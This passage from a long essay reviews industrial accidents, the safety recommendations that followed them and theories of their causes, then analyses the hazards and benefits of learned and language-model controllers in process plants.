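In 2007, the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board recommended that fuel depots fit automatic overfill prevention systems that are physically and electrically separate from the tank gauges. American investigators asked for better displays and training as well as more automatic protection.

| Recommendation | What followed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
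| Direct indication of relief valve position, and a safety display, after Three Mile Island | NRC requirements from 1980 | Yes |
| NTSB, 2005: better pipeline displays, alarm reviews and training | Control-room management rule, 2009 | Yes |
| NTSB, 2005: leak detection on liquid pipelines | PHMSA rule of 2019, with a 2024 deadline for existing lines | Yes, with exceptions |
| Buncefield board, 2007: separate automatic overfill prevention | Guidance from industry and regulators, 2009 | Indirectly |
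| CSB, 2007: industry standards on fatigue and safety indicators | American Petroleum Institute standards, 2010 | No |
| CSB, 2007: safety reviews of mergers and budget cuts | No such amendment to OSHA's main process safety standard | No |

The NRC moved fastest, partly because it could demand changes as a condition of running a reactor. But in 1989 it was still asking plant owners to certify that their safety displays met the requirements or to say when they would.

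In 2006, Congress ordered PHMSA to act on the NTSB's recommendations about pipeline displays, alarms and training. PHMSA issued the rule in December 2009, and companies had to comply in stages in 2011 and 2012. They must follow an industry standard when they install or replace SCADA displays, and check that the displays match the equipment in the field. Every month they must look for alarms that staff have inhibited and readings that staff have replaced with manual values for longer than a job requires. They must also limit operators' working hours and train them for abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise.

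The rule lets companies decide how many alarms are too many and set their own limits on working hours. It does not require an operator to stop the line after a leak alarm that nobody can explain.

The British guidance on fuel tanks works through an older duty. Companies must already take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and inspectors use the guidance to judge whether they have. It asks for overfill protection of at least the lowest grade in the international standard, which means a PFD no higher than 0.1. That would not have been enough for Tank 912, with its sticking gauge and an estimated 3.6 demands a year:

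3.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 overflows a year, or one every three years

Under the guidance, companies should also assess whether a tank needs a higher grade than the minimum. Operators who fit the minimum grade and neglect the gauge have misunderstood the guidance.

Safety rules also have to be enforced. CSB investigator Mark Kaszniak thought that thorough compliance with OSHA's 1992 process safety standard would probably have prevented the Texas City explosion. A required study of the tower's relief system was 13 years overdue, and BP could not produce it.

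### More automation, but separate and simple

Kaszniak called procedures the least reliable safeguard against process accidents and noted that modern control systems can stop the flow into a tower automatically. In the French count, 50 of 325 accidents happened in plants with too little automation, which supports his view. Investigators who ask for more automation usually mean a single-purpose device, such as one that closes a valve at a set level, that shares as little as possible with the ordinary controls.

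The bent tube in the Georgia freezer and the database edit at Bellingham show why separation matters. Simplicity matters too, because a simple trip has few enough states for technicians to test them all.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. Operators then get less practice, but must still take over when something unusual happens. An automatic shutdown for a rare emergency mostly avoids this problem, because operators seldom practise that task anyway. Automating start-ups, however, takes away the practice that teaches operators how the plant behaves.

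### Perrow and inevitable accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that better equipment or management could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties together make some accidents inevitable.

The first is complexity, by which he meant that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A plant with 2,000 components has nearly 2 million pairs that might interact:

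2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000

Most pairs of components never affect each other, but nobody can check them all, and accidents may involve three or four components. The second property is tight coupling, which means that processes run quickly and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it.

Perrow thought complex interactions and tight coupling make opposite demands on an organisation. Staff facing a puzzling fault need freedom to investigate and improvise, but in a fast process they must carry out fixed responses immediately. Extra safeguards do not remove this conflict, and they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power because he thought the possible consequences were too severe.

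The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that the theory explains very few accidents. Tank 912's gauge stuck 14 times before the overflow, and many operators at Grangemouth knew that the trip did not work. Even Three Mile Island followed a written warning about the same mistake. These plants had problems that people knew about and could have fixed.

Perrow replied that he had never claimed to explain most accidents. He reserved the term "system accident" for unexpected interactions between several failures, and attributed most other accidents to ordinary failures of components or management. That defends the theory, but it also means the theory explains little about most of the cases here. His warning about added safeguards holds up better, since the Bayview valve protected a terminal but helped to burst the pipeline upstream.

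The claim about conflicting demands is also open to question. Berkeley researchers studying aircraft carriers found crews that followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but let junior people make decisions when the pace rose. This finding may not apply to refineries, because a carrier's crew practises constantly while a refinery may start a unit only a few times a year.

### Leveson and inadequate control

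Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit the system must stay within, such as "liquid must not rise above the top of the tower". This can happen without any component breaking, as it did with the pressure regulators at Lawrence.

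Leveson applies the same analysis to devices, operators, managers and government agencies. Each issues commands, gets information back and relies on some picture of the thing it is trying to control. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- nobody and nothing gives it when it is needed
- it creates a hazard when given
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

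For each command, an analyst asks what incorrect model of the process could lead to it. The method treats the operators' decision to cut the injection of cooling water at Three Mile Island and the controller's overfilling of the Georgia freezer as the same kind of fault, although one involved people and the other a program.

Critics can reply that almost any accident looks like a failure of control afterwards. A snapped bolt, for example, becomes a failure to control the bolt's quality. A theory that fits every case is hard to test. The method also gives no probabilities, so a company cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on a second level sensor or a better relief valve.

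The theory is more useful before an accident. Linde's review of the freezer listed an alarm as a safeguard against a bubbler failure, although the alarm depended on the bubbler. An analyst who asked what would happen to each command if the level reading were false should have noticed this dependence. Leveson argues that engineers have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to design mistakes and software errors. Her argument gets some support from the SINTEF researchers, who warn that predicted failure rates are often at least ten times too low. But a company with a limited budget still has to rank its risks, and the ordinary probability calculations remain useful for valves and sensors with long failure records.

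### Hopkins and management

Hopkins puts more weight on what managers measure and reward. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), his book on Texas City, he argues that BP's leaders watched injury rates and costs, neither of which showed the risk of an explosion. The CSB likewise found that improvements at the refinery between 2002 and 2005 largely concerned slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while the condition of the process equipment worsened.

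A refinery can lower its injury rate without making an explosion less likely, for example by having workers wear gloves. Injury rates are still a tempting measure of safety because injuries are common enough to count. A refinery might have dozens of minor injuries a year and one major explosion in several decades. Hopkins wants companies to track things like overdue repairs and failed alarm tests, tie managers' pay to these measures, and have safety specialists report to someone senior enough to overrule a plant manager.

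An investigator who looks for bad management after an accident will nearly always find some. In 2004, BP's own auditors found common safety deficiencies across 35 of its business units. If 35 units had similar problems and one blew up, the problems alone do not explain why that one did.

Hopkins can answer that bad management raises the risk everywhere and chance decides where the accident happens. He can also point to warnings that owed nothing to hindsight. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". That sounds prophetic, but the site had already lost 23 workers in 30 years. If those deaths had come singly and at random, the chance of at least one in 12 to 18 months would have been:

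1 − e^(−23/30 × 1) ≈ 54 per cent, rising to 1 − e^(−23/30 × 1.5) ≈ 68 per cent

Although the planners needed no special insight into the tower to make that forecast, it shows that a fatal accident was a normal expectation at the site and that people there had put it in writing. I think this supports Hopkins better than the audits do.

### Whether the remedies worked

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. The accident happened when the country's reactors had completed roughly a tenth of the operating time they have now accumulated. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in that first tenth.

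In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost all its feedwater, and its relief valve again failed to close properly. An operator shut the block valve, and the core was undamaged. According to the NRC's inquiry, the new safety display was out of service at the time, so it did not help prevent damage.

Several accidents recurred where the known remedy was not in place. Caribbean Petroleum's tank overflowed two and a half years after the Buncefield board published its recommendation, which was not binding in Puerto Rico. BP's Toledo refinery had planned for a valve to close automatically at high level, but then left this out. In Lawrence, the gas-pressure regulators failed in the same way as those in El Paso 41 years earlier. Congress ordered stronger protection for low-pressure gas networks in 2020, and PHMSA proposed a rule in 2023. These cases show how slowly remedies spread between countries,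 companies and industries, and offer little evidence against the remedies.

The pipeline accidents are more troubling because San Pedro Bay and Main Pass came years after the control-room rule took effect, and in both cases the operators saw abnormal readings but doubted them. Better training and alarm reviews may have prevented other leaks, but they did not give these operators a quick way to check whether a leak was real or a firm rule about when to shut down the pipeline.

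Companies decide whether to carry out recommendations that have no legal force. Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release* reports that Didion Milling carried out all nine recommendations that followed a 2017 dust explosion. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that the owner of an Ohio resin plant gave no substantive response to five recommendations after a fatal explosion in 2021. The plant's owner pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges on 1 September 2026. The CSB wrote to the company again nine days later and got no reply.

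### The Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

The CSB was still operating in late 2026, although the White House had again proposed to end its funding. The administration argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Their work does overlap to some extent, since all three may investigate the same explosion. But after Texas City, the CSB told OSHA to inspect refineries more and enforce its rules better, and a regulator is less likely to reach that conclusion about itself.

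The proposal came in the same year as one of the CSB's largest investigations, into a caustic liquid tank that failed on 26 May at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster* reported that a House draft would cut the agency's budget by 43 per cent, from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million. The House committee then approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

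That bill had not become law by the start of the new financial year. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap that keeps federal funding at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version of the Interior and Environment bill on 12 November. Eight days later, Steptoe said that negotiations were deadlocked and a December shutdown was increasingly possible.

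Money is only one of the CSB's constraints. In June it had nine open investigations and only two of its five board seats filled. Catherine Sandoval, a former member, told reporters that companies report about eight chemical accidents a month and that the CSB can investigate only a small share of them. It still finished reports that summer on a warehouse fire in Georgia and an explosion at a Pennsylvania coke works.

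The CSB costs $14.4 million a year, and would cover that by preventing one accident as expensive as the San Pedro Bay spill every 11 years. Nobody can show how many accidents it prevents, because there is no accident to investigate when a plant follows a recommendation and has no explosion.

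## What these accidents imply for learned controllers

The controllers in the accidents described so far followed rules written by engineers. A few plants now also use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from data or from training in a simulator. Most of what follows about their hazards is therefore inference from how older systems failed. Recent experiments, almost all in simulation, test parts of it.

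### Learned controllers in use

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs a simulated plant, receives a score for the results and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that turns readings into actions) to raise the score. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) covers applications from batch reactors to supply chains. A learned set-point optimiser predicts how the plant would behave under different conditions and chooses or recommends values for the ordinary controllers to hold. A soft sensor estimates something that is hard to measure, such as a concentration, from easier readings such as temperatures and flows.

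ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a reinforcement-learning controller to run a distillation column at Yokkaichi since 2022. Before that, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, gives the company's account. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column alone for 35 days, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after almost a year of testing. ENEOS says the controller has worked for more than four years without problems caused by the model, and that steam use is about 40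 per cent lower than under manual control.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported in October 2025 that several such controllers were running the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent in electricity. The companies were still evaluating the installation, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2025).

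Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses learned models as advisers. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports the company's November 2026 announcement that the models were in live use at Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million pre-calculated simulations, and operators review each recommendation before changing anything. In a study by Evonik's researchers, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6 per cent on average after operators got a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. The company is now working on sending the models' results straight to the control system.

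Neither these accounts nor the studies below mention an accident at a real plant caused by a learned controller. That is weak evidence of safety. Most of the information comes from the owners and their supplier, and nobody cited here searched accident records systematically for such a case. The French counts of control-system accidents also stop before ENEOS switched its controller on. Even if the column at Yokkaichi has had no accident of any kind in four years, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 a year, since at that rate four clear years would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

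e^(−0.75 × 4) ≈ 0.05

Both reinforcement-learning sites kept their existing trips, and ENEOS also restricts the controller with fixed limits and lets operators switch it off.

### A stuck reading in the example tank

Suppose the example tank's inlet valve passes 100 cubic metres an hour when fully open, the pump draws out 50, and each metre of depth holds 20 cubic metres. The set point is 6 metres, and the level transmitter sticks at 5.9 metres when the real level is also 5.9.

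As in the earlier example, the conventional controller keeps opening the valve by 0.2 percentage points a minute. After t minutes, the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.2 × t cubic metres an hour, and the level has risen by:

0.1 × t² ÷ 60 ÷ 20 = t² ÷ 12,000 metres

The tank has 4.1 metres to spare, so without a trip it overflows after about 222 minutes.

A learned policy's response depends on its training. The three policies in this table are invented, but each could plausibly result from the training described.

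| Controller | Response to the stuck reading | Time until the tank overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Opens the valve by 0.2 percentage points a minute | 3.7 hours |
| Policy trained with healthy sensors and a steady supply | Opens the valve to 52 per cent and leaves it there | 41 hours |
| Policy trained with healthy sensors and a supply that sometimes weakens | Opens the valve by 1 percentage point a minute | about 2 hours |
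| Policy trained with stuck readings | Matches the inflow to the outflow | about a week |

A policy trained with a steady supply may learn to match the outflow and correct any level error in proportion. If the simulated supply sometimes weakens, the policy may also learn to treat an unresponsive level as a sign that too little liquid is arriving, and to open the valve further. That response was right in training because the transmitter always worked. If the transmitter sticks, the policy fills the tank faster than the conventional controller does.

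A test with working sensors and a steady supply might not distinguish these two policies, even though staff have nearly two days to notice the fault under one and two hours under the other.

The policy trained with stuck readings can learn that the level reading should change when the flows differ, and rely on the flow meters when the reading stays fixed. If the meters overstate the outflow by 1 per cent, the actual level then rises by 2.5 centimetres an hour. No policy can detect the fault from the flows while inflow equals outflow, because a healthy reading would also be steady. The policy could test the transmitter by opening the valve to 60 per cent for six minutes, which should raise the level by 5 centimetres. Training might not produce this test, but an engineer could program it in a few lines.

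Training on stuck readings also does not prepare a policy for every false reading. At Texas City the reading fell slowly, as operators expected during a start-up. A policy that had learned to discount only constant readings would probably have relied on it too.

All four controllers in the table would eventually let the level reach 9 metres, where the trip has to act. If the trip has its own sensor and valve, it protects the tank from a badly trained policy as well as from a conventional controller with a bad reading.

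### Experiments with faulty sensors

A stuck sensor changes what a controller observes but not the machine itself. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) applies this distinction to a simulated robot arm in which one joint's sensor always reports the same angle. *MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Furnace Temperature Control*, by Amna, Zeeshan and Raheel, proposes a learned method for a furnace whose temperature sensor has a constant error.

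The most systematic results concern soft sensors. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six types of learned model, plus three versions of one type with extra training to withstand faults. Their nine datasets covered batteries, air quality, racing cars and other systems. In each test they corrupted one input in one of ten ways, at 20 levels of severity, and measured how much the model's error grew.

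Readings stuck at a fixed value raised the average error the most, to 1.92 times normal, and partial flattening of high and low readings raised it the least, to 1.07 times. Models built from decision trees handled these faults well without special training. Only one type of model received that training, which made it more robust but less accurate when every sensor worked.

One of the nine data sets came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare controllers. The models had to estimate one chemical concentration from 33 readings. This was the easiest case, and for most models the average error rose by no more than about 1 per cent. But for every model, at least one combination of sensor and fault made its estimates no better than always guessing the average concentration.

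The two results are compatible because the average includes many harmless faults. If the failure of one of the 33 inputs doubles the error and the failure of any other has no effect, the average error rises by only 1/33, or 3 per cent. A company relying on the soft sensor would need to know which input doubles the error.

Brandt and colleagues also tested a remedy. They assumed that a separate detector had already found the faulty sensor and replaced its reading with a long-term average. A model trained with whole inputs missing then had an average error only 3.4 per cent above normal. That result depends on the fault being found first, and no controller acted on the estimates. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if a controller moved a valve in response to a wrong estimate and changed the process.

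### Experiments with unfamiliar conditions

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a company could tell in advance which controllers were safe to use. It compared learned and conventional controllers on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process. The tests mixed 70 per cent normal conditions with 30 per cent difficult ones, such as noisy or drifting measurements, delays and sticking valves. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5 per cent of conditions.

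They then added a gate that tests a trained controller in simulation and marks it as approved, rejected or undecided. If the result is undecided, a conventional controller runs the plant.

| Controllers | Share of deployed controllers that failed |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 29.4% |
| Conventional PID | 22.3% |
| Model predictive control with extra safety margins | 11.2% |
| Learned controllers approved by the gate | 4.4% |
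| The same, when conditions differ by 30 per cent from those specified | 19.4% |
| The same, with regular recalibration | 9.2% |

Standard reinforcement learning did worst, but ordinary PID was not much better, so the results do not favour conventional control in general. The gate made the largest difference. However, these failures are not accidents. On the paper machine, for example, the limits were on the paper's weight and moisture.

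The gate also comes with a statistical guarantee that at most 10 per cent of candidate controllers will be both approved and unsafe. If it approves only half the candidates, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the conditions in the specification, and the tests did not include stuck sensors.

Some learned controllers performed better than conventional ones. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) describes one that kept a simulated system stable when researchers halved or otherwise tightened the limits on its control signal, although it had not been trained with those tighter limits. A conventional controller became unstable. On a simulated chemical reactor with a limit on how fast the control signal could change, the conventional controller swung widely because its integral term kept growing while the equipment could not respond.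 Engineers have standard ways to prevent this, so a conventional controller that used one would be a stronger comparison.

*Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes* (2025) combines the approaches by building the structure of a conventional controller into the learned policy. It reports better results with set points outside the training range and with disturbances the controller could not observe.

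Another approach is to train a network to imitate a slower controller that engineers can analyse for safety. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested both controllers on a simulated reactor, using 100 starting states and running each test for 80 minutes. Neither controller broke a limit, and the network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20.73 for the slower controller. A hundred runs without a violation would alone be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, but a mathematical argument also supports the result. A proof that starts from the measured state would not protect against a stuck transmitter unless it allowed for a measurement error as large as the one the transmitter caused.

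### A language model supervising a simulated plant

General-purpose language models may also choose set points. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed one above the ordinary controllers of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The model received a summary of the plant's condition at regular intervals and whenever an alarm sounded. It could change set points within limits, switch on two protective functions that engineers had prepared, run a prepared procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move valves directly.

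Alhazmi created 13 situations and ran each three times for up to 48 hours. With the ordinary controllers alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. It never tripped with Claude Sonnet-5 supervising at high reasoning effort. Three other configurations, including two other models, had three trips in total across 117 runs.

A simple table of rules also prevented every trip in the 15 runs where the ordinary controls had failed, just by switching on the prepared functions in response to alarms. The language model was better at diagnosis, naming the cause in all 15 runs while the rule table did so in 2. However, Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of the model's diagnoses was right.

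The four configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action. In one of these runs, a model mistook a harmless disturbance for several simultaneous faults, and its corrections emptied a vessel and caused a trip. The interventions in the other 41 runs did no serious harm.

Alhazmi injected no sensor faults, and the simulated trips responded to the plant's true condition rather than to a sensor that could fail. The experiment therefore could not have reproduced the Georgia freezer accident, in which a bent tube disabled both the level control and the trip.

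### Hazards missing from the objective

HSE blamed specification for 44 per cent of the incidents in its sample. With reinforcement learning, part of the specification is the score. A simple one for the tank might be:

score = −a × (level − 6)² − b × energy used

The constants a and b set how much each goal matters. A hazard that appears nowhere in the formula costs the policy nothing.

At Texas City, operators kept the level high partly to protect the furnace tubes from overheating. A policy rewarded only for holding the level and saving energy might learn to reduce the flow of liquid through the furnace. If the simulator also omitted the tubes' temperature, nothing in training would discourage this behavior.

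A conventional level controller also has no information about furnace tubes, but it only moves one valve to hold one reading. An optimiser searches many combinations of settings for savings, so it is more likely to find a profitable one that nobody thought to forbid. This is an inference from what optimisers are designed to do.

Adding a penalty may not be enough if the accident is rare. Suppose it happens on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, and training covers 10,000 simulated hours. The chance that the policy never experiences it is:

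e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

Engineers can deliberately create a dangerous situation in training or impose a fixed limit on the controller, but only if they have thought of the hazard. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) emphasises building safety constraints into learned controllers.

The test that approves a controller contains similar choices. Jang and colleagues scored each run as 1 minus a weighted sum of how often limits were broken, how bad the worst results were and how long recovery took. The weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a run needed at least 0.8 to pass. A run with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 would score:

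1 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.84

The controller would pass despite breaking limits 10 per cent of the time. That might be tolerable for the moisture in paper but not for the level in a petrol tank.

Leaving a quantity out of the inputs can matter as much. Alhazmi's summary gave the target and measured product grades but not the difference between them. In the three runs where the only disturbance was a lower target, the language model took no action, and the grade settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. The model had both numbers from the start, much as the Texas City operator had readings for the flows in and out.

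### Retraining and drift

Retraining a controller counts as a change after commissioning, even if the valves, sensors and screens stay the same. A conventional controller may have two constants, and a reviewer can compare the old values with the new ones. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading them. The review therefore has to compare how the old and new versions behave, including during start-ups and when sensors fail.

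Some methods change the controller more often. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a model of a reactor, then proposes to adjust the policy with data from the real process, which could correct for errors in the model. But a plant that installs each update without testing it separately would repeat part of the mistake at Bellingham, where an employee edited the database on the computer that was running the pipeline.

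ENEOS revised its controller after a maintenance shutdown in 2022. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff say they are building another version and can return to the current one if it does not work. Being able to go back is a sensible precaution, but a new version might run well for months and fail only in an unusual situation.

The plant can also change while the controller stays the same. Heat exchangers get dirty, valves wear and suppliers deliver different raw materials. *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) warns that controllers trained on a simulator can easily perform worse when the simulator does not match the plant. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the share of approved controllers that failed rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent when conditions differed by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they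 differed by 30 per cent.

Management of change usually begins when somebody proposes an alteration, so gradual wear does not usually trigger it. A company would therefore need to set limits on how far the plant may drift from a learned controller's training data, and retest the controller when the plant exceeds them. Wear can also leave a conventional controller badly tuned, but its response to an unfamiliar reading is easier to predict.

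### What operators need to see

During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the learned controller. One manager told Yokogawa that the operators were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it.

It is reasonable for operators to trust a controller more as it keeps working, but that trust makes a rare fault harder to recognise. When they expect surprising but effective valve movements, a movement caused by a false reading looks correct. A display could help by showing which readings the controller is using, which it has rejected, whether a fixed limit is restricting its action, and what result it predicts. If the controller opens a valve and the display shows a predicted rise in level of 5 centimetres in six minutes, an operator who sees no rise has a reason to check the transmitter.

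Some designers prefer control methods that people can follow. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve a plant's operating recipe, partly because people still run or supervise most chemical processes. It demonstrates the method on a simulated polymerisation reactor.

A language model can explain its decisions in words, but the explanation may be wrong. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a model diagnosed a sticking valve when the real problem was the feed composition, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. An operator who believed the explanation might have sent a technician to the valve.

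Operators also lose practice, as Bainbridge predicted for automation in general. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the crews at Yokkaichi would have made about 140,000 adjustments in four years:

4 × 24 × 365 × 4 = 140,160

If the controller fails during a difficult disturbance, an operator may have to take over by hand, which newer operators have seldom done. ENEOS can stop the controller at any time, but that option would be more useful if operators regularly ran the process manually.

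### Running closer to the trip

With 0.01 demands a year on a trip whose PFD is 0.01, the example tank overflows once in 10,000 years. If an optimiser runs the tank closer to its limit and doubles the demands, the result is one overflow in 5,000 years:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 overflows a year

The trip is unchanged and would pass every proof test, so a company that looked only at its safeguards would not notice the increase.

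A small change can be enough to double the demands. Suppose they come from ordinary fluctuations in level that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, and the trip is a distance m above the set point. Then:

demand rate ∝ e^(−m² / (2σ²))

With the set point at 6 metres, the trip at 9 and σ at 0.75 metres, the margin is 3 metres. Reducing it to 2.87 metres doubles the demand rate, so an optimiser that ran the tank 13 centimetres fuller to increase profit would halve the average time between overflows.

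The same formula supports the case for learned control. If a better controller reduces σ from 0.75 to 0.6 metres and the set point stays at 6, demands fall by about 99 per cent. The company could also raise the set point to 6.6 metres without more demands than before. Whether learned control makes the tank safer or more dangerous therefore depends partly on how the company uses the steadier level. ENEOS says its controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target and that it would like to reach about 2 per cent to improve product quality, save energy and reduce the operators' workload.

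The formula leaves out stuck transmitters, blocked pipes and other faults that do not follow a bell curve. Steadier control does not make these faults less common, and a smaller margin leaves less time to respond to one.

There is little direct evidence for the argument. In the 15 hardest runs of Alhazmi's simulations, the reactor's peak pressure averaged 2,797 kilopascals under conventional advanced controls, which engineers had tuned for the plant's economics. It averaged 2,774 under the language model, which fed the reactor about 19 per cent less of one raw material. The trip was set at 3,000, so the economic controls left a margin about 10 per cent smaller. But those controls were not learned, and neither system caused a trip. The result shows a trade-off between production and margin, but no increase in demands on the trip. A company could look for such an increase by counting the demands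 on each trip before and after it installs an optimiser.

### What learned models might have caught

Learned models can also detect the faults that led to these accidents. A program can continuously compare every level, flow and valve position, including readings on screens that nobody has open. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times in about three months, which would have given a model examples to learn from if staff had recorded them properly. But a fixed rule comparing flow with level would also have caught the final failure. Simple checks could have helped elsewhere too, such as an alarm when the two instruments on Toledo's drum disagreed, or a time limit on filling the Georgia freezer.

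A learned model could do more than a simple check where the expected relationship is complicated. The simple flow check does not catch the fault in the French petrol tank's gauge, which read about 4.5 metres low but still rose with the petrol. The petrol that the gauge missed would have raised the pressure at the bottom of the tank by roughly a third of a bar. A model that had learned how pressure in the filling line depends on flow, friction and level might have detected that the tank was fuller than its gauge showed. The model would have needed a suitable pressure reading, and a pressure gauge at the base of the tank would have been more direct.

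Texas City would have been harder for a model trained on the plant's own history. The transmitter could not report a level above 9 feet, so the past data contained no measured level near the 158 feet reached in the accident. The level had also gone out of range in most earlier start-ups, and a model might have learned to treat that as normal. Three hours of feed with the outlet closed would probably still have looked unusual. A mass balance could have given a rough estimate of the level without any past examples.

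The strongest case for a learned model may be pipeline leak detection, where false alarms led operators to ignore real ones. In the earlier example, the hourly balance had a standard error of 10 cubic metres, and an alarm threshold of 20 gave about 200 false alarms a year. If a learned model predicted the effects of pump starts and changing deliveries well enough to halve the error, the same threshold would be four standard errors from zero instead of two, and false alarms would fall to about 0.3 a year. The chance that an alarm was true would rise from 1 in 4,200 to about 1 in 7, with no loss of sensitivity to leaks.

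Such a gain would be very valuable, even if operators still had to investigate each alarm, but retraining could undermine it. If a slow leak began before the company collected the new data, the model might learn that a small amount of missing oil is normal. A fixed mass balance run alongside the learned model would still show the missing oil.

Learned models may also give operators more time. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that a Honeywell system at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas has predicted five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. At Toledo, a warning 12 minutes before the fuel gas drum's alarm would have come at about 5:58 p.m., before naphtha began to overflow from the absorber tower. The article gives no figures for missed events or false warnings, and operators would need both to know how much to trust the system.
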